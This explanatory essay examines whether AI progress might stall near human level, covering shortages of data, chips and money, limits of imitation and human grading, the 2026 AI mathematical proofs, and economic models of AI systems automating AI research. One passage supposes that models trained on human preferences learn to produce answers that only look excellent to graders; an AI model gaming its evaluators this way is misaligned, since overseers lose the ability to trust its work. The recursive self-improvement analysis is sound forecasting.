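Human-written text is the input most likely to run out. Training datasets have grown about 2.7-fold a year, and *AI in 2030* puts the stock of public text at between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens. Epoch AI expects this stock to last until at least 2027, but a single training run could use all of it before 2030. The tenfold uncertainty about the stock's size shifts the date by only about 2.3 years, because datasets grow tenfold in that time.

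If text ran out, developers would need substitutes, because larger models alone can't make up for limited data. Images, video and audio could enlarge the stock of training data tenfold or more, according to *AI in 2030*, although in 2024 Epoch AI estimated only a threefold increase. It's also unclear how much training on video helps a model reason or write.

Synthetic data, which models generate, has no comparable limit on quantity. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems and answers to generate trillions of tokens of training data when developing its R1 reasoning model. OpenAI's models were already generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or tens of trillions a year.

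The quality of synthetic data is less certain. A model mostly writes the kinds of things it has already learned to write, so its output may not teach it the abilities it lacks. Tasks with checkable answers partly avoid this problem, because the program that marks the answers adds information the model didn't have. A shortage of human text would therefore probably slow progress less in programming and mathematics than in fields without reliable checks. Producing synthetic data also takes computation, which adds to the demand for chips.

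### Investment

Developers can overcome most of these shortages with enough money and time, so the main uncertainty is whether investors will pay, as Epoch AI also concludes. On current trends, the largest training cluster of 2030 would cost well over $100 billion.

The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) reported that they would spend nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still not have enough compute to meet demand. In June, Epoch AI projected that in the third quarter the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations. After that, they would have to borrow, raise capital or use their reserves to pay for further growth.

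The table compares these sums with the revenue of the two leading AI developers, as given in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' capital spending, 2026 | Nearly $700 billion | Expectation that Axios reported in April |
| All AI capital spending, 2026 | Nearly $1 trillion a year | Estimate by Epoch AI from May |
| OpenAI's compute spending, 2026 | $50 billion | Company plan, from testimony |
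| Anthropic's compute spending, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | Figure from Epoch AI in November |
| Anthropic's revenue, May 2026 | Over $47 billion a year | Unaudited run rate |
| OpenAI's revenue, February 2026 | Over $25 billion a year | Unaudited run rate |

A run rate is the revenue of a recent short period, often a month, scaled up to a year. It can be far from what a company actually earns that year, especially when sales change quickly. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than tripled in the following quarter, a pace that Epoch AI considers almost certainly unsustainable.

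### How disappointing models could cut investment

If a new generation of models disappoints, falling investment and slower progress could reinforce each other. Customers see little reason to pay more, so developers lower their revenue forecasts. Lenders then demand higher interest or refuse to lend, and cloud companies postpone data centres. With fewer new chips, researchers do fewer experiments and smaller training runs, and the next generation of models disappoints as well. *AI in 2030* describes a milder outcome, in which companies cut their spending on training and earn most of their money by running models about as capable as existing ones.

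Long contracts would delay such a decline. Investors have committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy Google's AI chips for Anthropic, which will lease them for five years. Five other projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion for data centres to house Anthropic's systems. When Anthropic announced its building plans, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI concludes from this case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. But lenders agreed to these deals during a boom, so the case is weak evidence of what they would do after a bad year.

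The same contracts could make a later fall steeper. Anthropic has to keep paying even if its sales drop, and it has other large commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) cites a reported agreement to pay Google $200 billion over five years, along with $100 billion to Amazon over a decade. Broadcom, which supplies the Google chips, guarantees most of the debt that pays for them, and Google guarantees part of the data-centre rent. If Anthropic couldn't pay, both suppliers would face losses just as they lost a major customer's business. Lenders have priced in some of this risk, charging 5.75 per cent interest on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5 per cent on the part without a guarantee, which also ranks lower for repayment.

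Several things could break the loop. Revenue could keep rising without better models if companies found more uses for the existing ones. The rental price of AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026 because demand exceeded supply. A government, or a company with large profits from other products, could pay for scaling through a bad period. After a crash, the installed chips would still work, and researchers could probably rent them cheaply. A method that got much better results from the same chips would give customers a reason to buy again.

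### Why algorithms may slow down as well

Better algorithms can make up for scarce chips only if researchers can keep finding them without using ever more compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, and that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

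In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer itself, cut compute needs by less than tenfold at this scale. Published estimates for other inventions added less than another tenfold, for a total of less than 100-fold at small scale.

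They attribute most of the difference to inventions that save more compute as models grow. To test this, they trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The team extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the switch to transformers and from Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data. At a budget of 10^16 operations, the gain would have been only about 20-fold.

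Much of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from two inventions whose benefit grew with compute. If compute stopped growing, that benefit would stop growing too. New inventions would also be harder to find, because an idea that helps mainly at large scale shows little benefit in a small test.

The evidence for this is limited. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. The team also didn't test training data or reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues fitted formulas to published results and found little sign that new algorithms had changed how fast error falls with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing. If so, they might look for other kinds of improvement once compute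 stopped growing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also argues that a fixed supply of compute might not hold back automated researchers.

### How much slower would progress be?

Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and that better algorithms make each operation three times as productive each year. Effective compute, which combines the two, then grows 15-fold a year. If every tenfold increase in effective compute improves AI by the same amount, the pace of progress is proportional to the logarithm of the annual growth factor. If compute growth fell to 1.4-fold a year and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would slow to log(4.2) / log(15), or 53 per cent, of its old pace.

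The reduced rates in the table are illustrative, not forecasts. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, so if developers' budgets stopped growing, they could eventually sustain roughly the 1.4-fold rate.

| Case | Compute growth per year | Algorithm growth per year | Effective growth per year | Pace of progress | Time per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
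| Old pace | 5× | 3× | 15× | 100% | 10 months |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 3.6× | 3× | 10.8× | 88% | 12 months |
| Compute growth falls sharply | 1.4× | 3× | 4.2× | 53% | 19 months |
| Algorithms slow as well | 1.4× | 1.5× | 2.1× | 27% | 37 months |
| Algorithms stop improving | 1.4× | 1× | 1.4× | 12% | 82 months |

The limit on the length of training runs would hardly matter by itself. Even at 27 per cent of the old pace, there would be a tenfold increase about every three years, which is a slowdown rather than a plateau. Only the last case comes close to a plateau.

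Researchers have made a similar calculation for the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to partly offset the slowdown.

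*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) predicts a larger effect. In its model, algorithmic progress depends only on the compute available for experiments. If compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress soon halves too, and so does the growth of time horizons. A fall from fivefold to 1.4-fold growth would therefore cut progress to 21 per cent of its old pace. The 53 per cent in the table assumes that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute growth, and the 27 per cent lies between these extremes. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

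They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI would reach 50 per cent success on month-long software tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. For 80 per cent success, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. Assuming that extra compute brings diminishing gains in task length also lengthened the delays, from two years to seven for week-long tasks at 50 per cent success.

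To check their model of AI progress, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizons rose with training compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, with some flattening at the top. They don't regard evidence from two families as decisive. Their model of progress assumes that extra research labour, human or AI, can't make up for missing experiments. If it can, progress would slow less than they predict.

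## Why might progress stop near human level?

Shortages of chips, power or money could slow AI at any level of ability, so an explanation for a stop near human level in particular has to involve people. Two possible explanations are that models learn from human text and that human graders judge much of their work, but both limits are weaker than they seem. A more serious obstacle is that reinforcement learning needs answers that can be checked, though this would hold back some abilities far more than others.

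### Learning from human text

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote. A perfect imitator would write as well as they do, mistakes included, and no better. The argument is that as prediction improves, a model's ability should approach that of the people it imitates and then stop improving.

Training on human text may not limit a model to human ability, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply 83 by 97 and then write "the factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97". To predict the last two numbers, a model has to factorise 8,051, which is harder than the multiplication. Similarly, a scientist writing a lab report can read the result off an instrument, but a model has to predict it from the preceding text. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law also has no term for the ability of the people who wrote the training text, so nothing in the formula changes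 when a model surpasses them.

A model can also beat the people it imitates by combining their choices. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with chess. Suppose ten players each find the best move 60 per cent of the time and otherwise make scattered mistakes. A model that imitates the group faithfully also does so only 60 per cent of the time. The paper proves that if all players contribute equally to the data, faithful imitation can't beat the best of them, because the model's expected score is the average of theirs.

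But developers can lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the move it rates as most probable, which in effect makes each move a vote among the ten players. As long as their mistakes are scattered, the best move wins every vote, and the model beats all ten.

To test this, the team trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the chess website Lichess. One model's training data included only games by players rated up to 1000, another's up to 1300 and another's up to 1500. The data contained the moves and results, but never the board or the rules. The team then rated each model from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both achieved ratings of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula,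 a player rated 500 points above an opponent scores about 95 per cent of the points.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't play like one rated 2000 who does the same. Consistent with this, they found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose, which leaves fewer scattered mistakes for a vote to remove. But all three models were the same size, which may also have kept them at about the same level.

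The experiment refutes the claim that a model can't outperform the people whose work it was trained on, but a model that learns only by imitation may still stop improving at the point where those people's mistakes no longer cancel out. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. Their theory also covers experts who each know a different subject, in which case the model can outperform every one of them overall. A model trained on a whole library could be a passable doctor, lawyer and engineer at once without being better at medicine than the best doctors.

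To get past human level, a model needs feedback that doesn't come from imitating people. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, far surpassed the champion programs of its time. Human text is therefore a plausible limit only for models that learn from nothing else, and developers no longer train their leading models on human text alone.

### Human graders

For work that no program can grade, such as advice or essays, developers ask human graders to compare answers and then train the model to write the kind the graders prefer. Once the work is beyond the graders' understanding, they can't tell an excellent answer from one that only looks excellent. It seems to follow that training improves a model up to about the graders' level, and after that only teaches it to impress them.

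That conclusion puts the limit too low, because people can often judge work they couldn't do. A diner can tell which of two soups is better without being able to cook either. The limit is the best work graders can recognise, which is usually better than the best they can produce. Hobbs and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which experts compared AI and human work on precisely specified digital tasks from 44 occupations. The experts rated the leading model's work as equal or better 47.6 per cent of the time. People can still grade work at that level, and the argument only becomes serious well above it.

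Developers can also help graders by having one model list possible errors in another model's answer, so that the grader only has to check each item. Or developers can wait to see the results of using the answer. A doctor may not understand why a model recommends a drug, but a clinical trial can show whether patients recover.

Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) points out that medicine and materials science have no equivalent of the software that checks mathematical proofs. Experiments can partly fill this gap, but each one may take months or years, and reinforcement learning needs results from thousands of attempts. Without a competent way to grade attempts, progress in these fields would be very slow, but it would not have to stop at any particular level.

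### Work that is hard to check

The futurist Ramez Naam expects AI to become superhuman in fields such as chess, Go, formal mathematics and parts of programming, where machines can generate unlimited practice and mark it almost perfectly without waiting for people or the physical world. People who argue for a plateau add that most skilled work does not meet these conditions. If reinforcement learning is now a main source of progress and works only where results can be checked quickly, then AI will fall behind in judgement, long open-ended projects and learning on the job.

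AI progress might stall on tasks where feedback is slow and hard to interpret. A computer can check a model's solution to an equation in seconds, but a head teacher who introduces a new reading scheme has to wait years to find out whether it worked. Even then, a stronger intake or a better teacher could explain the result.

One reply is that computers can check more and more kinds of work. Mathematicians used to check proofs by reading them, which took months for the 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In 2024, a group of mathematicians began translating that proof into code that a computer can check, and they expected the project to take years. Anthropic reported that its model Claude produced such a translation in 11 days, largely without help.

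Someone still has to define success. In mathematics, a person has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians care about, which usually means reading a few lines. In open-ended work, defining success is a large part of the job. A couple can't give their wedding planner a test that the day must pass, and they may not know what they want until they see the first proposals.

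Another reply is that skills learned in fields where answers can be checked could carry over to other fields. A model that has learned to notice its own mistakes in algebra might also notice them in a business plan. Nobody knows how much carries over. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

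### How long AI took to cross the human range

If human level were a natural stopping point, past AI programs should have stopped there. AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, measured how long these programs took to go from matching weak human performers to matching or surpassing strong ones.

| Task | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 50 years |
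| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet (sorting photographs into categories) | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

In every task where AI Impacts tracked programs after they reached the top of the human range, the programs went on to exceed it. Go programs became superhuman by 2017 and kept improving until 2020, when the data end, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that image classifiers improved for another five years after matching trained people.

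AI was slow to go from beginner to champion level, especially in chess, where AI Impacts found that it took half a century. That range is wide enough that AI could spend decades "near human level" while improving the whole time. Someone who followed computer Go in the 1990s could easily have mistaken slow progress for a stop.

These cases are weaker evidence about work that is hard to check. AI Impacts could measure progress on these tasks because each has a clear score, such as whether a program won a game.

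### The mathematical results of 2026

AI has moved past both human text and human graders most clearly in mathematics. Mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language in which a small program, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the ones before. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, according to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

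*Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in July, AI resolved a problem that had been open since 1939, and that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. Two months later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to this problem. In October, OpenAI released another 722 manuscripts with 372 groups of results.

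On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis describes how prime numbers are distributed. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a second result on the Navier–Stokes equations, stronger than OpenAI's. The table shows how far outsiders had checked these results by the end of November.

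| Result | What outsiders could confirm | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | The Lean code compiles, and mathematicians broadly accept the proof | A readable account of the ideas |
| OpenAI's October results | Anyone can run the Lean proofs that OpenAI published for many of them | Formal proofs of the rest, which depend on expert readers |
| Riemann Hypothesis | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof | A readable account of the ideas |
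| Second Navier–Stokes result | Nothing yet | A numerical certificate on which the proof depends |

The details of OpenAI's proof come from NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), and those of the October release come from The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the joint certificate for the Riemann proof. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims a more general version, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). As of early December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award him the prize. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside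 the team had checked the second Navier–Stokes result.

These models did more than repeat what people had written. In another case, AI constructed a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had ruled out, and mathematicians now think the paper was wrong, according to Quanta Magazine.

The results are weaker evidence that AI has insights humans could not reach. The Navier–Stokes result is mainly evidence that AI can work quickly and for long periods. Mathematicians had expected that problem to be the next of the prize problems to be solved, and OpenAI used some 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, at a cost that NPR put at $6–10 million. For the Riemann Hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps that he had not mastered.

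*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports a specialist's view that the proof also draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Few people, if any, know all of it. That breadth fits Zhang and colleagues' idea of a model that combines many specialists, but their theory doesn't cover connecting the specialists' knowledge in a long chain of reasoning, which involves much more than taking a vote.

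The proofs are also some of the best evidence for the checkability argument. OpenAI's system got the logic right but wrote it up badly, and Lean can check only the logic. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, complained that the 166-page paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines, and he admitted that the code was full of garbage. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team compressed it to about 76,000 lines. So within a single field, AI was superhuman at finding a correct proof but worse than a competent graduate student at explaining one.

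AI is patchy even at finding proofs. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release and published 372 groups of results, or fewer than one group for every ten problems. But today's failures are a poor guide to permanent limits. The certified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came three months after Scientific American wrote, in August, that neither people nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself. Shortly before that article, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis and improved a related result instead.

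### What current systems still do badly

Hobbs and colleagues, using evidence up to October 2025, listed areas where people outperformed AI, including continual learning, unfamiliar problems, physical tasks and changing social situations. They also found that invented facts and other errors made systems unreliable, and that reasoning got much worse in languages with little written text. A year later, Naam still described models as needing far more training data than people, learning poorly from experience and failing at tasks people find straightforward. OpenAI's models, for example, still sometimes need help even with short research tasks inside the company.

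Continual learning means that a system gets better at its work while doing it. A new employee who is told never to call a customer before noon still remembers this months later, and after a year of such details she also has a feel for what that customer will accept. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after training. It can read notes from earlier conversations, but they contain only what somebody thought worth writing down, and a feel for a customer is as hard to write down as the ability to ride a bicycle.

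Developers could retrain the model on its experience at work, but models need many examples, and one office may provide only a few of each kind. Thousands of copies doing the same job could pool their experience. That should work well for a call centre but badly for the only archivist in a small museum. Better notes and pooled experience could narrow the gap without a new architecture. If they don't, continual learning is the missing ability most likely to keep AI below human level in many jobs during a plateau.

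Systems with superhuman average performance can still fail in unfamiliar situations. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Live Science that ordinary players can easily beat "superhuman" Go programs (*Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*). He attributes this to neural networks representing concepts piece by piece, which leaves gaps. A program that outplays champions in normal games can therefore lose to an amateur who finds a gap. If Russell is right, more training would fill many gaps, but users could never be sure that none remained.

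In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up language models was unlikely to lead to AGI. The survey predates the mathematical results of 2026, and the question was about scaling, so the answers don't show what respondents expected from other improvements to the same models.

### An average over an uneven profile

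If progress stopped for these reasons, "human level" would describe only an average, which depends on which abilities one counts and how one weights them. Suppose a job needs ten equally important abilities, and an AI system scores 150 per cent of a skilled person's level on five of them and 50 per cent on the rest. Its average is 100 per cent, or human level. Raising the five strong abilities to 200 per cent would increase the average to 125 per cent, but the system still couldn't do the job alone.

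The following profiles illustrate how AI might perform in three jobs if progress stopped near human level. They extrapolate from the strengths and weaknesses of AI systems in late 2026.

A software developer would find that the AI writes and repairs code much faster than she can when tests define the result. It would be about as good as she is at routine design decisions. It would be worse at working out what a client wants, which Naam contrasts with the parts of programming that are easy to verify. It would also be worse at maintaining a ten-year-old system whose oddities nobody has documented, because she learned them from years of breakdowns.

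A translator already competes with systems that match human quality on a benchmark for widely spoken languages, according to Hobbs and colleagues. During a plateau, the system would work faster and in more languages than any human, and would translate an ordinary contract between English and Spanish about as well as she does. It would be less dependable in a language with few written texts, and worse in a tense negotiation, where she has to decide within a second whether an ambiguous remark was an insult or a joke.

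A hospital nurse would work with a system that could answer more questions about drug interactions than anyone on the ward and check doses without fatigue. It would write handover notes about as well as he does. It couldn't lift a patient or change a dressing without a capable robot, and it would be worse at calming a frightened man who refuses treatment. It might also miss that a patient seems different from yesterday if nobody has recorded the change.

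## Could AI systems that do AI research end a plateau?

AI systems could help people find a way out of a plateau. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them. They could keep testing new training methods even while their own abilities stood still. Each improvement they found would make AI research cheaper or better and so help them find the next one. This loop could restart progress, but only if it increases research capacity faster than improvements become harder to find.

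### The feedback condition

Economists have a standard model of how research speeds up or slows down. Let A stand for software efficiency, which is the amount of AI work a developer gets from a fixed stock of chips, and L for research labour. Then

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling the number of researchers makes A grow twice as fast if λ is 1, but only 1.41 times as fast if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves its percentage growth rate for the same number of researchers.

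If a company has a fixed number of human researchers, A therefore grows more and more slowly. Now suppose that AI does all the research. When efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so L is proportional to A. Putting this into the formula gives

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

where k is another constant. If λ is larger than β, every improvement makes the next one come faster. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. When r is below 1, each takes longer.

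Fully automated research can also plateau. If β is 1 and λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last. If the first doubling of training efficiency takes 4.5 months, the current doubling time Chan and colleagues use, the eleventh would take 12 years, even with a thousand times as many automated researchers as at the start.

If λ is 1.2 instead, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. The series 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + … adds up to about 7.7, so infinitely many doublings would take about 7.7 times as long as the first, or just under three years.

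The model must break down before then. Chan and colleagues note that researchers have to solve some problems one after another, that chips can only run so fast, and that r must fall below 1 as software nears its physical limits. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord adds that growth can become infinite only if the time each round of the loop takes rapidly approaches zero. A round might consist of training a model, using it for research and training the next model with its findings. If that always took at least a month, there could be at most 12 rounds a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would stay finite.

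### Estimates of the loop's strength

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that this loop could cause an intelligence explosion. In their illustrative model, as Naam describes it, research output grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. Falling costs let a developer run more of them on its existing chips, but each improvement takes more work than the last. The outcome depends on the balance between these two effects, represented by r.

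The main estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past software progress in three subfields of AI with the growth in research labour. They measured labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are much wider, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last is entirely above 1.

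Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. If these values held and nothing else limited progress, it would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half of full automation.

A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, although extra researchers usually get in each other's way. Computing power grew over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from larger computers. Chan and colleagues accept that this would make r too high, and that r would be lower if compute grew slowly or not at all. This matters most for a plateau caused by a shortage of chips. Other errors could make the estimates too low. For example, most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and a brilliant automated researcher may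 be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, examines whether the loop of AI improving AI research already sustains itself while people still do part of the work. It measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. On its figures, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. It also assumes that efficiency and research effort have grown equally fast, each roughly tripling every year. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would therefore have to roughly double research productivity, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

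They then compared this figure with the gains reported at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At 15 per cent per point, research productivity would have risen more than ninefold between the two models. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, or about 9 per cent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but that the gain per point has been rising.

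Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, that would mean AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. This is lower than the engineers' own estimate but close to the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much AI speeds up research today, which nobody has measured well.

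These results don't contradict Ho and Whitfill's, because their r describes what would happen after AI had taken over all of the research. A feedback loop can be too weak while people do much of the work and become strong enough once they no longer do.

### Experiments need chips

The model so far leaves out experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use chips. If adding researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips, a company with millions of automated researchers and a fixed stock of chips would soon have most of them waiting to run tests.

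Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how far labour can replace experimental compute. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, that would suggest that compute and labour can replace each other.

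They estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips. If it is above 1, plenty of labour can make up for a lack of chips, but if it is below 1, the scarcer of the two holds research back. Their first model gave 2.58, which would make a software-driven explosion at least possible.

The second model assumes that progress depends on how many experiments researchers can run at nearly the scale of the leading training runs. Those runs have grown so quickly that each such experiment has become more expensive, even though computation has become cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more experiments. Better algorithms don't help either, because they make the experiments and the leading models more efficient in the same proportion.

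We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. For the second model, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a changing ratio could distort both models' results.

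The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Researchers have long used small models to predict how larger ones will perform, and automated researchers might get better at it. But a team limited to small tests might reject inventions that, like the transformer, bring most of their benefit at large scale.

### The work that AI can't do

People could also become the bottleneck. If a fifth of all research time goes on tasks that only people can do, research can never become more than five times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates efficiency gains, which give developers more AI labour from the same chips, from capability gains, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. The distinction is especially important in a plateau, when efficiency may keep improving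 but capability hardly does. Developers would then have more and more automated researchers, but people would still have to do the same tasks.

A plateau in general ability doesn't rule out progress in the skills that AI research requires. Much of this research has quick and clear tests, such as whether a change makes training faster. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will accelerate in such "narrow" skills but be slow in broader ones.

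They also expect such progress to come in spurts. Suppose two processes each use half the computation needed to train a model. If AI eliminated the computation used by one, training would need half as much, and further work on that process would achieve nothing. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. A program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

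An experiment by METR fits this pattern. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their results roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors reported needing about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so the exact point at which they levelled off means little.

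### Would millions of agents help?

AI systems that do research have an obvious advantage over human researchers because a company can copy them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if AI systems as good as human experts cost no more to run than today's models. In his second essay, Naam argues that this many AI researchers would achieve much less than people imagine.

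Naam distinguishes between speed and intelligence. Many agents can get through a pile of separate jobs quickly, but he thinks they add much less on a single very hard problem. He also compares how quickly returns could diminish. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents. If it grows as the tenth root, doubling output takes 1,024 times as many. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of the number of agents adds a fixed amount of output. Naam reads the best evidence on large teams as showing logarithmic returns or worse.

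The loop could not sustain itself if research output grew only logarithmically with labour. Suppose that one unit of labour produces one unit of research, each doubling of labour adds one more unit, and β is 1. After ten doublings of efficiency, a company has 1,024 times as many automated researchers, but they produce only 11 times as much research. The next percentage gain is also 1,024 times as hard, so progress runs at about 1 per cent of its original pace.

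*Lossy self-improvement* makes a similar argument without the mathematics, and expects more repetition and friction as developers add agents and compute.

Naam's curves are less certain than his logic because he extends them to a billion agents, far more than the teams of about 100 in his main comparison. Two curves that look alike at 100 agents can be very far apart at a billion. If the experiments used test scores, the curves would also flatten as scores neared the maximum.

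The type of task also matters. A thousand agents working on one puzzle may all get stuck at the same point, but AI research consists of many thousands of partly separate questions, and for these a company mostly needs speed. The curves also describe today's models and ways of organising them, and Naam expects to revise his conclusions as better data come in. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations used about 10,000 agents, but nobody has published how far 100 would have got.

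### The philosophical case against an explosion

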